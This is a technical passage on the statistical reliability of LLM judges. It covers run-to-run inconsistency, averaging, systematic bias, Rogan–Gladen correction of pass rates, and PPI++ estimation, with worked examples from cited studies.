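Some newer studies found less consistency, even at temperature 0. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had a fixed version of GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 difficult prompts at that temperature. When she ran the same instructions again, the verdict changed between a win, a loss and a tie on 21.2% of the prompts. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each at temperature 0. The chance that two runs disagreed about an item ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to almost 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

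Yorke's figure is probably higher because her two models were almost equally good, so many comparisons were close. When she repeated a run, GPT-4.1's verdict changed on 43.4% of the prompts where it had shown no preference, compared with about 5% of those where it had shown a strong preference. If the same is true of traces, the least stable planning scores will be those of traces that fall between two anchors, such as one that combines an equation with enumeration.

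Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical runs. Computers round numbers, so the order of additions matters. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of this batch can change the order of the additions. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which the researcher can't control. A tiny rounding difference can then change which of two almost equally likely words the judge picks, and the rest of its reply may change too.

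Anyone who runs an open model on their own computers can avoid this by using calculation routines that give the same result for every batch size. The scores will then repeat exactly, but they won't necessarily be more accurate. Haldar and Hockenmaier compared three ways of using their judges on SummaC, and measured balanced accuracy against human labels:

| Judge | One run, on average | Majority of three runs | No sampling |
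|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

The conclusion that turning off sampling hurts performance has weak support, because the drops of 0.2 to 0.7 points are no larger than the usual variation between single runs. The gains of 1.2 to 2.5 points from a majority vote are more convincing.

The type of question also affects self-consistency. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), 91% to 97% of structured exam questions received the same mark in all five runs at temperatures of 0.4 and 0.8, while essay marks varied between runs even at temperature 0. Grading execution is more like marking a structured question, and grading planning is more like marking an essay, so planning scores will probably vary more.

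High self-consistency can also be a sign that a judge makes fewer distinctions. When Yorke asked GPT-4.1 for a verdict without reasoning, only 5.6% of outcomes changed between runs, but the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%.

### Why averages stay steady

Although a fifth of Yorke's outcomes changed, the average score barely changed. Three identical runs gave 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 on a 100-point scale. Between the first two runs, the outcome changed on 105 prompts, 56 in favour of one model and 49 in favour of the other, so the changes nearly cancelled out.

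*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a benchmark for German public administration. GPT-4o Mini scored 200 items ten times on each of several measures, on a scale from 0 to 1. A single item's score typically varied by about 0.05 between runs. Averaging over 200 items reduces this to 0.05 ÷ √200, or about 0.0035, which gives a 95% interval about 0.014 wide. The reported intervals were 0.009 to 0.021 wide.

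Whether such an interval is narrow enough depends on how far apart the models' scores are. The benchmark's 39 models scored between 0.46 and 0.78 on summarization, so neighbours in the ranking were less than 0.01 apart on average. Dalerci and colleagues therefore recommend reading the ranking as broad tiers. In Yorke's experiment with 28 models, a change of about a point moved one model from 11th place to 7th and back.

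Score error was less of a problem for comparing models in *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions that have lists as answers. A judge scored 9,045 answers from each of three Claude models five times. Between 86% and 90% of the answers received the same score every time, and no model's average varied by more than 0.0017. The smallest gap between two models' averages was 0.027, about 16 times as large.

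### Averaging several runs

Suppose a judge scores each of n traces k times. Let σ be the standard deviation of one trace's score between runs, and let τ be the standard deviation of the traces' long-run average scores. Then

variance of the overall average = (τ² + σ²/k) ÷ n

Scoring each trace k times divides only the run-to-run part of the variance, σ², by k. Adding traces reduces both parts. With τ = 1.2, σ = 0.6 and 500 traces, the standard error is 0.060 with one run per trace and 0.055 with five. Scoring 1,000 traces once each lowers the standard error to 0.042 and takes 1,000 calls, compared with 2,500 for scoring 500 traces five times.

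Ayyagari's main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, kept the same top three and top five models in all ten runs, yet four to six of the nine gaps between neighbouring models were too small to be statistically clear. Most of that uncertainty came from the limited number of prompts, so the problem would have remained even with a perfectly repeatable judge. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs so that readers can see how often the judge changes its verdicts, but for comparing averages, extra programs are usually a better use of the same budget.

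Repeated runs are more useful when single scores matter, for example when a researcher selects training traces by their planning score. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges scored answers to 29 questions 50 times each. The share of the variance in scores that came from lasting differences between answers was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. If r is this share for a single score, the share for an average of k scores is

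k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Three runs would therefore raise GPT-4o-mini from 0.58 to 0.81, and five would raise it to 0.87.

Like kappa, r falls when all the traces are about equally good, even if the judge is fairly steady. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) makes a similar point about another reliability coefficient, which was 0.52 for one judge but would have been the same for an error-free scorer on those responses.

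Averaging repeated scores does not reduce systematic error. Suppose a judge scores a type of trace 0.5 points too high on average, and its scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.6. The typical error after averaging k runs, √(0.5² + 0.6²/k), is 0.78 points with one run and 0.58 with four, and it never falls below 0.5. Lowering the temperature doesn't help much either, since it hardly changed how severely Sunkavalli's essay judges scored.

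*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) shows how large this error can be. Two small open models and nine people scored 300 short answers from 0 to 100, and each model scored every answer three times.

| Judge | Same score in all three runs | Correlation with people | Average difference from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 97.3% | 0.275 | +23.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.3% | 0.340 | +9.5 |

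The more consistent judge was less accurate. GPT-2, a very weak model, wrote all the answers, and both judges are far behind current ones, so the size of the errors may be different with newer models. The nine people also agreed with one another unusually closely, with an average correlation of 0.967.

Systematic error is often larger than run-to-run noise. When Dalerci and colleagues had three judges score the same items, scores varied two to four times as much between judges as between runs of one judge. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), the judges' tendencies to score consistently high or low accounted for more than 94% of the variance of the benchmark score in its standard set-up on MT-Bench.

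Scoring each trace only once probably had little effect on the averages that Vashishtha and colleagues reported. Each model produced at least 1,440 traces per test set. If o4-mini graded all of them and its scores varied by one point between runs, the average would vary by only 1 ÷ √1,440, or about 0.03 points. Systematic error is the more serious source of uncertainty in their results.

### Correcting a pass rate

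Systematic error is easiest to correct for yes/no verdicts, such as whether every value in a trace is correct. Let π be the true pass rate, the share of traces that really deserve a yes. Two numbers describe the judge:

- Se (sensitivity) is the share of true passes that the judge passes.
- Sp (specificity) is the share of true failures that the judge fails.

The judge passes a share Se of the good traces and wrongly passes a share 1 − Sp of the bad ones, so the pass rate it reports is

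p = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)

Solving for π gives

π = (p + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, after Rogan and Gladen's 1978 paper on screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2025) applies it to language models.

Suppose a judge with Se = 0.9 and Sp = 0.8 passes 60% of a model's traces. The true pass rate is (0.60 + 0.8 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.4 ÷ 0.7 = 0.571. As a check, out of 1,000 traces, the judge would pass 514 of the 571 true passes and 86 of the 429 true failures, for a total of 600.

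The error is larger for very weak and very strong models. With this judge, a model with a true rate of 20% would score 34%, and one with a true rate of 95% would score 86.5%. The judge overstates true rates below two-thirds and understates those above. It shrinks every gap between models by the factor Se + Sp − 1, here 0.7, so the 75-point gap between these two models appears as 52.5 points.

### False gaps between models

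If the judge has the same error rates for every model, its errors shrink the gaps between the models' scores but keep the models in the right order. If the error rates differ between models, they can create a gap in scores between two equally good models.

Suppose two models both have a true pass rate of 50%, and the judge's sensitivity (Se) is 0.9 for both. The judge catches 80% of the first model's failures but 70% of the second's.

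| Model | True pass rate | Sp | Reported pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.55 |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.60 |

The second model appears to be five points better. With 2,000 traces per model, the usual 95% interval for the difference is about 2 to 8 points, so the false gap would be statistically significant. Running the judge again or adding traces would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

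A judge's error rate might differ between models because of self-preference or because the models write differently. A wrong sum is easy to see in a trace that lists the state after every pass of a loop, but harder to notice in one that condenses ten passes into a sentence, so a judge might miss more errors by the model that writes less.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found an even worse case in real data. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions with known answers, and two judges marked each response correct or incorrect. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but the judges' raw verdicts made it look 12.7 and 11.5 points less accurate, and neither 95% interval included zero. One judge, Gemma 4, was from Gemma's own family, so self-preference is an unlikely explanation.

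Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates can widen the false gap between them. In the example with two equal models, applying the first model's Sp of 0.8 to the second gives (0.60 + 0.8 − 1) ÷ 0.7 = 0.571, so the false gap grows from 5 to 7.1 points. In Fiedler's biology data, a shared correction put Gemma 33.0 and 21.8 points behind.

Fiedler therefore recommends estimating Se + Sp − 1 separately for each model before applying the same correction to them. For biology, one judge's values were 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, a clear warning against a shared correction. But a shared correction can mislead even when the values are similar. On mathematics questions, the estimates for the two models were statistically compatible and the models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction still showed Gemma behind by 8.9 and 5.7 points.

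### How many labels a correction needs

To estimate Se and Sp, people label a sample of each model's traces without seeing the judge's verdicts. If the judge passes 90 of 100 traces that people passed, Se is about 0.9. If it fails 80 of 100 that people failed, Sp is about 0.8. Most of the labels for execution can come from program states.

Because these estimates come from a limited sample, they add to the uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give this formula, apart from a small-sample adjustment:

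variance of π = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + π² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here n is the number of traces the judge scored, m₀ is the number of labelled failures, and m₁ is the number of labelled passes. The table continues the example with a corrected rate of 0.571, n = 2,000, and equal numbers of labelled passes and failures.

| Labelled traces | 95% interval for the true pass rate |
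|---|---|
| 50 | 0.43 to 0.71 |
| 200 | 0.50 to 0.65 |
| 800 | 0.53 to 0.62 |
| Unlimited | 0.54 to 0.60 |

The uncorrected rate of 0.60 has a much narrower interval, from 0.58 to 0.62, but that interval misses the true value.

Narrowing the interval to a width of 0.1 takes about 600 labels in this example. Lee and colleagues mention a case where about 200 are enough, but the corrected pass rate there is zero, so half the interval is cut off. They also show that the labels need not be split evenly. When the same judge passes a model 90% of the time, the best sample has about six times as many true passes as true failures.

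Comparing two models takes more labels. With 200 labels per model, the corrected difference between the two equal models is 0 ± 12 points. The correction removes the false gap, but 200 labels per model are too few to detect a real gap of 5 points.

The people who label the sample could also estimate the pass rate directly, without a judge. In the example, 200 random traces graded by people give an interval of ±6.9 points, slightly narrower than the ±7.4 from the judge with its correction. A judge with Se and Sp of 0.95 would narrow the corrected interval to ±4.2. Lee and colleagues' formula implies that a judge with equal Se and Sp must be right at least 85% of the time to improve on human labels alone, even with unlimited traces. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences between chatbot answers met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

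Another method, PPI++, starts from the human labels and uses the judge to refine them:

estimate = human pass rate in the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on all traces − judge's pass rate in the sample)

The weight λ depends on how good the judge is. Suppose people pass 55% of the labelled traces, and the judge passes 58% of the same traces and 60% of all traces. With λ = 0.7, the estimated pass rate is 0.55 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.564. If the judge is useless, λ falls to about 0 and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. In Fiedler's biology data, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points instead of 4.8.

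PPI++ needs a labelled sample that resembles the model's other traces, so a sample made by inserting errors into correct traces would not be suitable. The Rogan–Gladen correction can use a sample with a different share of failures, but it still assumes that the judge catches inserted errors as often as natural ones. A random sample of each model's own traces suits both methods.

With λ = 1, the same formula works for a 1-to-5 planning score. If the judge averages 3.8 on all of a model's traces but scores 0.4 points higher than people on the 100 traces that people also graded, the corrected average is 3.4. If the judge-human difference has a standard deviation of one point, the uncertainty with 100 grades is about ±0.2 points for each model and ±0.3 for the gap between two. Vashishtha and colleagues could have used such a sample to check whether their 7-billion-parameter model really planned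 better than the 32-billion one. Grading 100 traces from each model would take about ten hours at three minutes per trace, and could confirm a difference in planning scores larger than about 0.3 points.
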